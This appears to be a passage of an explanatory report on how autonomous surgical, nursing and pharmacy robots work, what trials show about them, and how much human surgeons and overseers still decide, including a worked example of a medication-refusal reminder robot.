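ROBODOC did better in other trials. In one, surgeons who prepared the thigh bone by hand caused five fractures, significantly more than in the robotic group. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, which pools randomised trials of hip replacement, reports dislocations in 4.4% of robotic operations and 0.7% of manual ones. Only 12 of the dislocations followed robotic operations, so nearly all of those probably came from Honl's trial. The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence about other robots.

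German hospitals used ROBODOC widely from the 1990s, and patients later sued over injuries such as muscle and nerve damage. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over what doctors had told a woman whose nerve was injured in a ROBODOC operation. The court did not treat the use of a new method as malpractice in itself, but held that doctors must tell patients when a method may carry unknown risks. The robot's autonomy did not relieve the doctors of that duty. The woman still lost, because they had warned her about nerve damage, which is also a known risk of conventional surgery.

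The main trial of TSolution One's knee version before clearance took place at several hospitals but did not randomly assign patients, according to Hackensack Meridian Health. It tested safety and effectiveness, but without random assignment it is poor evidence that patients do better with the robot than with a skilled surgeon working by hand.

### AquaBeam: cutting the prostate with water

AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate, which can press on the urethra and make it hard to urinate. The robot cuts away tissue from the inside with a high-pressure jet of salt water. Its use is growing quickly, with more than 13,400 US procedures on AquaBeam and HYDROS in the third quarter of 2026, according to its maker, PROCEPT BioRobotics (2026).

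Suppose a man chooses this operation after tablets have failed. Once he is under anaesthesia, the surgeon passes the cutting instrument through the urethra and places an ultrasound probe in the rectum. Two arms clamped to the bed rails hold the devices still. The surgeon aligns the devices and marks the parts of the prostate on the live ultrasound image, as the FDA's decision in Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* (2017) describes. The surgeon uses these marks to set the angle and depth of the cut along the length of the gland.

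The software restricts what the surgeon can plan. The HYDROS jet can cut no deeper than 24.3 mm, and a protected zone surrounds the *verumontanum*, a small ridge where the ducts that carry semen open. The surgeon can change the length of this zone but not its default orientation in cross-section, according to the FDA (2025). Older AquaBeam software let surgeons plan cuts deeper than the limit they had set, and only warned them with flashing purple lines. A version that the FDA (2024) cleared prevents this, except in the median lobe, the part of the prostate that can bulge into the bladder.

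After approving the plan, the surgeon starts the jet with a foot pedal and watches on ultrasound as it removes the tissue. A motor moves the nozzle, but the surgeon can change the pump's power or stop the cut. Federal rules require makers of this type of device to train surgeons to do so. When the jet finishes, the surgeon decides whether to make another pass.

The arms hold only the instruments in place, and the system's main components do not include a tracker attached to the patient's body. If he moved, his safety would depend largely on the surgeon noticing that the image had shifted and stopping the jet. Anaesthesia makes such movement unlikely, and the cutting lasts only about four minutes.

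AquaBeam's maker designed and ran the WATER trial, which randomly assigned 181 men to AquaBeam or to standard surgery, in which the surgeon removes tissue with an electrically heated loop. Neither the men nor the staff who followed them up knew which operation each man had received.

| Outcome | AquaBeam (116 men) | Standard surgery (65 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Average symptom score before surgery | 22.9 | 22.2 |
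| Average symptom score after six months | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Men with complications that counted towards the main safety measure, by three months | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Persistent retrograde ejaculation among sexually active men | 11.3% | 36.4% |
| Average time spent cutting | 3.9 minutes | 27.4 minutes |
| Average length of whole procedure | 32.8 minutes | 35.5 minutes |

Retrograde ejaculation, in which semen goes into the bladder instead of leaving the body, accounted for most of the difference in complications. Relief of symptoms was similar. Cutting the tissue took 23 minutes less with the robot, but the whole procedure was less than three minutes shorter, which could easily be due to chance. *Treatment Algorithm for Management of Benign Prostatic Obstruction* reports that after three years, 4.3% of the AquaBeam group and 1.5% of the other group had needed further treatment. That is about five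 men compared with one, too few to show which operation's benefits last longer.

Bleeding was more serious in men with large prostates. The heated loop seals blood vessels as it cuts, but a water jet leaves them open. In WATER II, a maker-sponsored study without a comparison group, 10 of 101 men needed a blood transfusion and five went back to the operating theatre to stop the bleeding, according to *Pharmacological and interventional treatment of benign prostatic obstruction*. Surgeons now often seal bleeding vessels by hand with heat after the robot has finished. A later study of 801 men found transfusion rates of 1.4–2.5% with this approach. It probably included more men with smaller prostates, so the change in technique may not explain all of the improvement.

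The bleeding could happen without any error by the robot, because the jet could remove exactly the planned tissue and still leave vessels open. Surgeons therefore should not use AquaBeam on a man who cannot safely stop taking blood thinners. Whether he can stop is a clinical judgement that comes before any plan for the cut. Other serious injuries, such as damage to the rectum, are rare but possible, according to *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia*.

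Urologists have nonetheless become more confident in the operation. In March 2026 the European Association of Urology strongly recommended offering it as an alternative to standard surgery, particularly to men who want to preserve ejaculation, according to PROCEPT BioRobotics' *EAU Guidelines Upgrade Aquablation® Therapy to Strong Surgical Recommendation for BPH* (2026). American guidelines recommended it in May for prostates of 30–80 mL, according to the company's *AUA Guidelines Strengthen Recommendation for Aquablation® Therapy* (2026).

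### Why surgeons can approve a whole plan in advance

Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. Registration therefore only has to find one rotation, *R*, and one shift, *t*, that take each point *p* on the scan to its position *q* in the operating theatre:

*q* = *Rp* + *t*

Bone is rigid, so a single rotation and translation align every point on it in the scan with the patient's body. A surgeon who approves the plan on a screen can therefore see almost exactly what the robot will remove. A loop of bowel bends and slides as the surgeon handles it, so robots that operate on such tissue have to revise their plans as they go.

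Registration can still go wrong. If the rotation is off by 1°, a point 100 mm from the centre of rotation will be about 1.7 mm out of place. The robot would then carry out a good plan in the wrong position, so the surgeon checks the registration before cutting.

The prostate is soft and can change shape after the cut is planned. AquaBeam largely avoids this problem because the plan is made on live images with the instruments already in place, which leaves the gland little time to change shape before the water jet starts. The surgeon can also compare the cut with the plan throughout.

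Supervision is also more realistic here than for a physician who approves a prescription renewal every 18 seconds, because the surgeon watches one patient for a few minutes and can see many faults. But stopping the robot cannot restore bone or prostate tissue it has already removed, so much of the protection has to come from the plan, the registration and the limits on the tool.

The surgeon's approval also covers only what is in the plan. ROBODOC's plan described the bone but not the muscles around it, and AquaBeam's plan describes the tissue to remove but not how to stop the bleeding. In both cases, the surgeon remained responsible for what the plan left out.

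Surgeons using future bone-cutting robots may approve the intended cuts without knowing the exact path the robot will take. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of 21 knee replacements. The intended cuts still came from a plan, but the model generated each movement during the operation from the scans, live video and tracking data. It had an average success rate of 86% in seven trials on an artificial knee.

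### Does the surgeon decide when software proposes the plan?

Lee and colleagues note that current level 2 and level 3 robots limit risk by making the surgeon review the robot's actions and decide which it should carry out. How much the surgeon decides depends partly on where the plan came from, which a robot's level does not always make clear. TSolution One is rated level 3 because of its planning software, but in Innolitics its maker says only that the software "aids a surgeon in planning" the implant's position.

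AquaBeam, which Lee and colleagues graded at level 2, has moved towards more automatic planning. On HYDROS, an optional AI feature identifies the edge of the prostate and places four landmarks along it: the start of treatment, the bladder neck, the middle of the prostate and the end of treatment. The surgeon can move the landmarks and must authorise treatment. This seems closer to level 3, although the robot still cuts in much the same way. PROCEPT BioRobotics (2024) said at launch that the AI would "suggest an optimal treatment plan", but also that the robot would follow a "surgeon-defined" one.

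Both descriptions can be true if the surgeon checks the suggestion. Checking it is easier than checking many other AI recommendations because a misplaced bladder neck landmark should be visible on the ultrasound image, though the surgeon needs enough experience to recognise the error. In the same announcement, the urologist Brian Helfand said that the system's suggestions would help surgeons learn the procedure faster. But a surgeon who has always started from the software's landmarks may find it harder to spot a bad one.

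A suggested plan can also contain a choice about values. Sparing more tissue around the verumontanum may protect ejaculation but leave more of the obstruction behind. One man may accept a higher chance of another operation to avoid that side effect, while another may care only about urinating normally, so no single plan is best for both. The surgeon makes this decision only by asking the patient what he wants and changing the plan to match, because accepting the default without asking leaves the choice to whoever designed it.

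The maker could help to settle how much surgeons decide by reporting how often they move the suggested landmarks, how far they move them and whether the changes improve results. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a version of HYDROS with more automatic registration. The maker tested this version with simulated operations, cadavers and checks of the software and electronics, none of which can show how carefully surgeons review a plan during a real operation.

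Shared planning also complicates liability. If the software misplaces a landmark and the surgeon approves the plan, an injured patient may have a claim against both the surgeon and the maker. According to Nordqvist, a 2026 white paper from SAGES, a society of American surgeons, says clinicians, healthcare systems and AI developers may share responsibility. None of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review went through full FDA approval, so their makers generally cannot rely on *Riegel v. Medtronic* for protection from such claims.

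## Experimental robots that operate on soft tissue by themselves

Unlike bone, soft tissue stretches when pulled, changes shape with each cut, and bleeds. A surgeon usually cannot approve the whole plan in advance, so the robot has to make choices during the operation. Researchers have built several robots that do this on organs from dead animals, on artificial organs and in a few live animals, but none is on sale.

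### Why a fixed plan fails

To save as much of a cancerous kidney as possible, surgeons often remove only the tumour and a layer of healthy tissue around it, called the margin. Cutting into the tumour can leave cancer behind. A CT scan taken before the operation shows where the tumour is. But once the surgeon lifts the tumour to cut beneath it, the kidney no longer matches the scan, and the margin hides the tumour from view.

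*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot from Johns Hopkins University that makes a new plan before every cut. The team tested it on model kidneys made of a water-based gel, which they cast from the CT scans of four patients. One arm carried a camera and an electric cutting needle, and the other held the tumour with a vacuum gripper. Each cut beneath the tumour involved these steps:

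1. The camera captures the visible surface of the kidney in three dimensions.
2. A neural network estimates where the tumour, margin and kidney now lie, including the hidden parts. The team had trained it on thousands of simulated cuts to the same patient's kidney.
3. The software plans the next cut, aiming to stay 6 mm from the tumour.
4. A human supervisor approves the plan or sends the robot back to step 1.
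5. The robot cuts at 2 mm a second while the gripper gradually pulls the tumour away.

The robot removed all eight tumours intact, in 77 cuts. The team also tried a version that captured the kidney only once and assumed that the tumour and margin would keep their shape. This version failed on all four kidneys. It cut into three tumours, and the supervisor halted the fourth attempt when the cutting needle came too close to the gripper. Kilmer and colleagues think the margin stretched as the gripper pulled, so the robot cut closer to the tumour than planned. Both versions used the same arms and tools, so this is good evidence that repeated planning led to the better results.

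A urological surgeon also removed four tumours from these models without cutting into any. The surgeon took under four minutes on average, compared with 12 for the robot, and removed less than half as much healthy kidney. But the surgeon's closest cuts passed about 0.6 mm from the tumour, compared with 2.2 mm for the robot. Part of the difference comes from the 6 mm target, which the surgeon did not have to follow. A wider margin gives more protection against leaving cancer behind but reduces kidney function, and a patient with only one kidney might want a different balance from the one the researchers chose for the robot before it started.

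The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, rejecting about one plan in five, usually because the network's estimate did not match the visible kidney. The team also had to reattach the gripper by hand three times. The eight successes therefore depended on both the robot and its supervisor. The supervisor reviewed each cut beforehand, which is close to level 4 on Lee and colleagues' scale because the robot offered a single plan for approval. But the supervisor could not see the hidden part of the tumour either, and surgeons often learn that they have cut into a tumour only when a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later.

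### From STAR to SRT-H

Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins, which built the kidney robot, had already automated part of an operation on live animals. In 2022, its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) rejoined the cut ends of the bowel in four pigs. Krieger said it did better than surgeons who performed the same task, according to TechRound. But STAR needed specially marked tissue and a tightly controlled setting, and it followed a predetermined plan, according to The Robot Report.

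The group's next system, SRT-H (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), learned by copying people. It uses the arms of a da Vinci to clip and cut the two tubes attached to a pig's gallbladder. In a complete gallbladder removal, the surgeon first clears away tissue to find the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it, then clips and cuts both, and peels the gallbladder off the liver. SRT-H did only the clipping and cutting, in 17 steps. It grasped the neck of the gallbladder, placed three clips on one tube and cut it, then did the same to the other. After each clip or cut, the instrument returned to its starting position.

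Two AI models share the work. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains how:

- **The high-level policy** decides what to do next. Every three seconds it processes the five latest images from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) and produces an instruction in ordinary language, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. It also judges whether something has gone wrong. If so, it issues a correction instead, such as to move the right arm to the right.
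- **The low-level policy** moves the arms. It receives that one instruction, along with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon can read what the robot is about to do and replace an instruction by speaking. The surgeon can learn more from these instructions than from motor commands, although the instructions do not include the reasons for them.

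The training data came from 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*). Neither was a clinician, but a surgical trainee with long experience of gallbladder removal had taught them. They deliberately started some recordings with the instruments in the wrong place, then demonstrated how to recover. In one video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once and the high-level policy redirects it to one.

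This ability to recover matters because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. A robot that got each step right 98% of the time and could not correct itself would complete all 17 steps in about 71% of operations (0.98¹⁷).

### What eight successes prove

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders not included in its training data. The high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would, but nobody steered the arms. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

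Eight successful operations are too few to show that a robot rarely fails. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.69⁸). Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in fewer than one in 100 gallbladder removals. By the rule of three, showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 operations without a failure. The kidney robot also succeeded eight times, but this is slightly weaker evidence because the team used each of its four kidney designs twice.

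The organs were also easier to operate on than those of many patients would be. To collect the training data, people first dissected each gallbladder until both tubes were clearly visible. They excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. If the same share of patients had abnormal anatomy, about 75,000 of the more than 750,000 gallbladder removals in the United States each year would involve anatomy the robot had not been trained on.

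This preparation left the most dangerous judgement in the operation to people, who identified the two tubes to cut before SRT-H started. A surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct may cut off the liver's drainage. SRT-H's instructions refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which are usually the gallbladder's duct and artery.

### Operations on live animals

A live animal breathes and bleeds, unlike an organ on a bench. In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that a robot had removed the appendix from live rabbits. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. They used the recordings to train a model that controlled two robotic arms, then tested it on four other rabbits.

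The surgeon inserted the instruments and handed over control. The robot approached the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and cut it with an electric current. The surgeon pressed a key to start each phase. In three of the four rabbits, the robot finished in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. All four survived the week of follow-up.

In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward position at the handover between human and machine. A safety limit on its joints stopped it before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The model therefore never failed in a live animal, but testing it alone would have missed this failure of the complete system. The failure also shows why somebody present must still be able to do the operation. With three successes in four attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 25%.

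Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. They had built software to recognise the phases from video, but during the operations its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. The surgeon therefore decided when the robot should stop lifting and start cutting, a small decision that comes just before an irreversible step.

In their earlier simulations, the model reproduced the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately as the team let more of the image-processing network adapt during training. But the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A regulator that relied on accuracy against recorded operations could therefore approve the least safe version.

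MicroPort MedBot tested its Toumai robot on the bile duct of a live 30 kg pig in China in December 2025. The robot clamped and cut the duct by itself, completing 88% of the procedure at the first attempt and then correcting the rest, according to News of Bahrain's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. How much the other 12% matters depends on the type of error, because a robot can retry a missed clip, but a cut through the wrong duct is permanent.

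Holding the camera is safer to automate than cutting. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the surgeon's view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects and gave a better view than human assistants did. A poor camera angle wastes a few seconds but does no lasting damage, which may be why robots have already controlled the camera for whole operations, while cutting robots handle only parts of them.

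### Humanoid robots and the first patients

Some operations that sound autonomous are teleoperated. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, 2026), published in *Nature* in July 2026, describes two operations on large mammals at the University of California San Diego. In one, a humanoid robot removed a gallbladder with a human surgeon assisting, and in the other, two humanoids worked side by side. The New York Sun headlined its article *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), but explained in the line underneath that surgeons controlled the robots' movements.

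In UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the robots made no surgical decisions. They are smaller and less expensive than conventional surgical robots, weighing 60 pounds each rather than about 1,800. But the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots because the team had to recalibrate the humanoid robots several times.

AquaBeam already removes soft tissue from patients, but it follows a cutting plan the surgeon has approved. A trial of Polaris, a cataract surgery robot, probably comes closest to a more autonomous operation on human soft tissue. In October 2025 the eye surgeon Uday Devgan used it on ten patients. He controlled the robot throughout five of the operations and combined control with supervision in the other five, according to Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*. ESCRS's *The Robotic Revolution in Cataract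 Surgery* explains that Polaris can propose a path for its instruments and follow it by itself once the surgeon has validated it.

Krader does not specify which steps the robot performed while the surgeon only supervised. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025), from the university where the technology began, describes a surgeon controlling the instruments from a cockpit and does not mention autonomy. None of the ten patients had an adverse event, but with only five partly supervised operations, the true rate of adverse events for such operations could still be as high as 45%. Devgan, who calls supervision without control the "holy grail", consults for the robot's maker and owns shares in it, according to Eyefox's *World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery*.

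### What people still decided

| Operation | Tissue | What people did during it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and cutting the gallbladder's tubes (SRT-H) | Organs from dead pigs | Loaded clips and changed tools | 8 of 8 |
| Removing the appendix | Live rabbits | Inserted the instruments, started each phase and could take back control | 3 of 4 |
| Removing a kidney tumour | Gel models | Approved every cut, reattached the gripper and could cut the power | 8 of 8 |
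| Removing the gallbladder (humanoid robots) | Large live mammals | Controlled every movement | 2 of 2 |

In all of these experiments, people chose the operation. The robots did not have to decide whether a patient needed surgery or obtain consent, and they could not change the purpose of an operation after an unexpected finding.

Suppose a surgeon starts to remove a woman's gallbladder because of gallstones and finds a hard lump in its wall that might be cancer. The surgeon could carry on, stop after taking a sample, or refer her for a larger operation that also removes part of the liver. She agreed only to have her gallbladder removed, and she can't be asked while she is under anaesthetic. The surgeon has to consider what the lump probably is, the risks of each choice and what she would want, and may decide to close the wound and talk to her first.

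The kidney robot's replanning is much narrower. It can move the next cut when the tissue stretches, but the goal is always to remove the same tumour with a 6 mm margin. Kilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the network could not adjust for any tumour growth since the scan.

### Is stopping a bleed a clinical judgement?

Controlling bleeding is harder to classify as either a physical task or a clinical decision. At the Chinese University of Hong Kong, a robot clipped blood vessels, held tissue aside and picked up gauze by itself in a live animal (CU Medicine's *CUHK’s newly created embodied intelligence platform successfully completes the world’s first multi-task*). Clipping a vessel that a surgeon has pointed out is a physical task, because the surgeon has set the goal.

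If a clip slips off the gallbladder's artery and blood covers the view, somebody has to work out where the blood is coming from. It might be the small artery the surgeon meant to close anyway, or a larger one that supplies part of the liver. Clipping blindly could block that larger artery or damage the bile duct. Pressing on the area for a few minutes might stop the bleeding. If it doesn't, the surgeon may need to open the abdomen, which is more reliable but leaves the patient with a bigger wound and a slower recovery.

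Stopping a bleed can take clinical judgement about what to sacrifice, as well as physical movement. Under a standing instruction, a robot could reasonably apply pressure or suction immediately, much as Sedasys paused propofol when a patient's breathing slowed, but closing an unidentified vessel is closer to choosing a treatment.

The experiments provide little evidence on how well a robot would handle bleeding. The organs SRT-H operated on had no blood flow. Its developers added red dye to simulate blood, which tested whether the software could cope with a change of colour but not with blood that keeps pooling. The gel kidneys could not bleed, and although the rabbits could, the robot's task ended with the cut and did not include controlling any bleeding.

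### Can a surgeon take over in time?

The kidney robot cuts at 2 mm a second, so it takes three seconds to cross a 6 mm margin, which Kilmer and colleagues give as the supervisor's time to react. But the closest cuts passed about 2.2 mm from the tumour, and if the needle had turned towards it there, the supervisor would have had about one second.

The rabbit robot's instruments could move at up to 50 mm a second, fast enough to travel 6 mm in 0.12 seconds, before a person can react. The team therefore relied partly on automatic limits. The current could flow only if five conditions held, including closed jaws on the cutting instrument and an operator's switch. The controller would also stop the robot if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point, and under the model's control none strayed by more than 0.84 mm. Such limits work well against erratic movements, but they would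 not stop a smooth cut through the wrong structure, which only someone who understood the anatomy would recognise as a mistake.

Slower movement gives the surgeon more time but can harm the patient. In this type of kidney surgery, surgeons usually clamp the kidney's blood supply, and the damage increases the longer the kidney goes without blood. Working on a gel model, where delay does no harm, the robot took about three times as long as the surgeon, partly because it kept moving its arm between taking images and cutting.

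A surgeon who has only a fraction of a second to stop a cut does not really control it, and blaming that surgeon for the result would be a clear case of Elish's moral crumple zone. The surgeon has more influence before the movement starts, and can approve a plan, as the kidney robot's supervisor did, or refuse to let the robot begin when the anatomy is unclear.

Distance would make taking over even harder. Devgan expects surgeons to supervise cataract robots from a few feet or a few thousand miles away. A remote surgeon could reject a plan or stop the robot if the connection held. But in the fourth rabbit the problem was the robotic arm, and the animal needed a surgeon in the room who could pick up the instruments and finish.

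## Robots in nursing, pharmacy and home care

Robots that carry supplies, pack tablets or lift patients do much simpler physical work than robots that remove tumours, and hospitals have used some of them for years. *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care* (Nieto Agraz, Pfingsthorn and colleagues, 2022) found 133 robotic systems for nursing in a search that ended in June 2020. The table lists seven tasks in rough order of how close they come to the patient and to clinical judgement.

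| Task | Example | What the machine does alone | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies | TUG, a hospital delivery cart | Drives to the ward | Staff who load and unload it |
| Picking and packing medicines | PillPick, a pharmacy robot | Picks, wraps and labels single doses | A pharmacist beforehand and a nurse afterwards |
| Drawing blood | Aletta | Finds a vein, inserts the needle and fills the tubes | A trained member of staff who supervises |
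| Lifting | Yurina | Takes the patient's weight | The caregiver who directs it |
| Reminding | Nao, a small humanoid robot | Chooses when to remind and when to call for help | The overseer, once the robot sends a message |
| Handing over pills | Evondos, a home dispenser | Releases a packet at the set time | The pharmacy that fills the packets, and home-care staff who receive alerts |
| Giving drugs | Insulin pump | Adjusts the dose | The user, and the clinician who chose the settings |

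The amount of physical contact a robot has with a patient doesn't always match the amount of judgement its task requires. A lifting robot may hold a patient's whole weight without making any choice about treatment, while a reminder robot that may never touch anyone has to respond somehow when a patient refuses a medicine.

### Carrying supplies and packing medicines

The TUG robot drives itself through hospitals, carrying medicines, meals or linen. Nieto Agraz and colleagues rate its autonomy as high and note that patients have no contact with it. If it brings the wrong box, a nurse can usually see the mistake before it affects anyone.

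But even a delivery robot may have to choose between tasks. Nieto Agraz and colleagues give the example of a robot whose battery runs low when it should be preparing an urgent medicine. It could finish the job and then stop working, or recharge first and deliver the medicine late. The German Ethics Council recommends sharing such decisions with the people affected, so the robot could ask a nurse. More simply, a hospital could rank its deliveries in advance or keep a second robot charged.

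Mistakes in packing medicines have more serious consequences, because a patient may swallow whatever is in the packet. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doctors send orders electronically, a pharmacist reviews them, and a PillPick robot then picks and wraps each dose with a barcode. UCSF announced in 2011 that its robots had prepared 350,000 doses without an error. By the rule of three, the true error rate was probably below one in 100,000, provided staff would have noticed every mistake.

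That figure measures only whether the packet matches the order. In 2013 a UCSF doctor meant to give a 16-year-old boy one tablet of an antibiotic. The ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the order came out as 38½ tablets. A pharmacist approved it, and the robot packed all 38½ correctly. The nurse's barcode scanner confirmed that they matched the order, and the boy swallowed them. He had a seizure but recovered, as Robert Wachter recounts in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

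The robot packed the order without error, but accurate packing could not replace the pharmacist's check, which was meant to catch a dose that made no sense for this patient. A hospital could program the robot to refuse any order above a maximum dose, much as an insulin pump has an upper limit. Some patients need unusually large doses, though, so a person would still have to decide on the exceptions.

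### Drawing blood and lifting patients

A robot that draws blood has to find a vein under the skin and put a needle into it without going through the other side. Leipheimer and colleagues at Rutgers University reported the first human trial of a hand-held device that does this with ultrasound. It succeeded in 87% of 31 volunteers. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 70% to 96%. The device also did better on people whose veins were easy to find, who are also the easiest for a nurse to draw blood from.

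Aletta, a blood-drawing robot made by the Dutch company Vitestro, locates the vein, takes the blood and applies a dressing. One staff member can supervise several of the robots. In 2024 Vitestro began a trial in Dutch hospitals that it planned to extend to 10,000 patients. In 2025 the robot still had no FDA clearance, and American hospitals were preparing to test it.

Aletta autonomously performs a physical task, drawing blood for a test that a doctor has already chosen. The patient can see the needle coming and pull her arm away, a form of control that a patient under anaesthetic lacks. But somebody still has to know whether the patient faints at the sight of blood, or should not have a needle in that arm because of earlier surgery.

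The Japanese robot Yurina can lift a patient from a bed, carry them and serve as an electric wheelchair. The caregiver controls it by voice or touchscreen and works beside it throughout. Because Yurina carries out the movement itself once it has a command, Nieto Agraz and colleagues call its autonomy high, though slightly lower than TUG's. On Lee and colleagues' scale for surgical robots, Yurina would be closer to level 2.

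Lifting robots could spare caregivers the back injuries they get from lifting people, but whether they do depends on the routine of the ward. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese nursing home that tried a lifting robot called Hug. Staff stopped using it after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time they could have spent with the residents.

### One refusal, hour by hour

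Home-care services in the Nordic countries use Evondos dispensers, which release a packet of pills at the set time. If the patient doesn't take the packet, the dispenser locks it away and alerts the service. It cannot detect whether a patient who takes the packet swallows the pills.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson wanted a robot to respond to refusals with more discrimination. In *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010), they describe programming a Nao robot to walk up to a patient, bring the medicine, talk to him and e-mail an overseer if necessary. The overseer, typically a physician, first enters five things:

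- the time the medicine is due;
- the most harm that missing it could cause;
- how long that harm would take to develop;
- the most good the medicine could do;
- how long it would take to lose that benefit.

The robot balances three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each possible action gets a positive number if it fulfils a duty and a negative number if it violates one. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the values for a refusal that would cause one degree of harm:

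| | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | +1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | −2 |

Simply adding up the differences would give zero and no answer. The robot instead uses a rule that a machine-learning program derived from cases on which ethicists agreed. It notifies the overseer if at least one of these conditions holds, where each difference is the value for notifying minus the value for not notifying:

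1. The difference in preventing harm is at least 1.
2. The difference in doing good is at least 3.
3. The difference is at least −1 for harm, −3 for good and −1 for autonomy.

The first two conditions let the robot override a refusal. The threshold for harm is much lower than the one for benefit, which matches the common view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. The third condition covers cases where notifying someone hardly affects the patient's autonomy, for example because the patient has asked for the nurse.

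Suppose an 80-year-old man in an assisted-living home takes a drug for Parkinson's disease at 10 a.m. Without it, he will gradually become too stiff to walk safely. His doctor enters one degree of harm, which takes four hours to develop, and two degrees of benefit, which he would lose over eight hours. These figures are invented, as is the steady rate at which the harm develops and the benefit is lost.

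After *t* hours, notifying scores +*t*/4 for preventing harm and not notifying scores −*t*/4, a difference of *t*/2. The scores for benefit are the same, because two degrees over eight hours is a quarter of a degree an hour. The difference in autonomy is always −2, which rules out the third condition.

| Time | What happens | Difference in harm | Difference in benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
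| 10 a.m. | The robot brings the drug. He is talking to a friend and says "later". | 0 | 0 | Accept the refusal |
| 11 a.m. | The robot reminds him again. He ignores it. | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accept the refusal |
| Noon | He still has not taken the drug. | 1 | 1 | Notify the overseer |

The robot therefore calls for help when the harm is halfway to its maximum. If the doctor had entered eight hours instead of four, the robot would have waited until 2 p.m.

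If he lost the drug's benefit by missing it but came to no harm, the robot would notify the overseer at 4 p.m., when the difference in benefit reached 3. If the benefit were one degree instead of two, the difference could never exceed 2, so the robot would accept his refusal however long it lasted.

### Is calling the nurse a clinical judgement?

When the robot notifies someone, it escalates the problem, as a heart monitor's alarm does, without diagnosing or treating anything. The nurse who responds makes the clinical decision. The doctor has also made the most important judgement by estimating how harmful a missed dose would be and how soon the harm would occur. On this view, the robot only calculates from the doctor's estimates.

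The robot's silence after a refusal is harder to classify. The man with Parkinson's disease might refuse his tablet because he feels dizzy whenever he stands up. His drug can lower blood pressure, so another dose might make him fall. The doctor entered the harm from missing the drug but not the harm from taking it, and the robot treats this refusal just like the one about talking to a friend. A nurse would probably ask why he didn't want the tablet and then measure his blood pressure, but no nurse knows he has refused it until noon.

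If the robot accepts a refusal, a clinical question can go unanswered because nobody trained to recognise it has heard about it. The robot would need a separate rule to call a nurse at once if the patient mentions a symptom. To follow that rule, it would have to recognise what counts as a symptom, which is much closer to clinical judgement than comparing two numbers.

Repeated refusals are another difficulty. Missing one cholesterol tablet does almost no harm, so a doctor who considers each dose separately might enter no harm and a small benefit. The robot would then never report a refusal, even if the patient refused every day for a year. A doctor who foresees this could ask the robot to report any patient who refuses three days in a row.

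The home could also have the robot list every refusal for a nurse to read at the end of the shift. This later review would take little effort and would catch both the dizziness and the year of missed tablets. But it would also give staff a record of every time a competent adult said no, and the duty to respect autonomy was meant to limit that kind of reporting. For a later version of the system, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) scores a reminder at 0 for autonomy, a warning at −1 and notifying someone at −2.

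Notification also helps only if somebody responds in time. If the overseer reads the noon e-mail at 2 p.m., the man will already have suffered the full harm the doctor predicted.

### Whose values are in the rule?

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) tested rules of this kind by asking five ethicists 28 questions each about medication reminders, reconsidering a treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of the 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

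One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the agreement rate is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from cases used to train the system, so the test is weaker evidence of how it handles new situations than the headline figure suggests.

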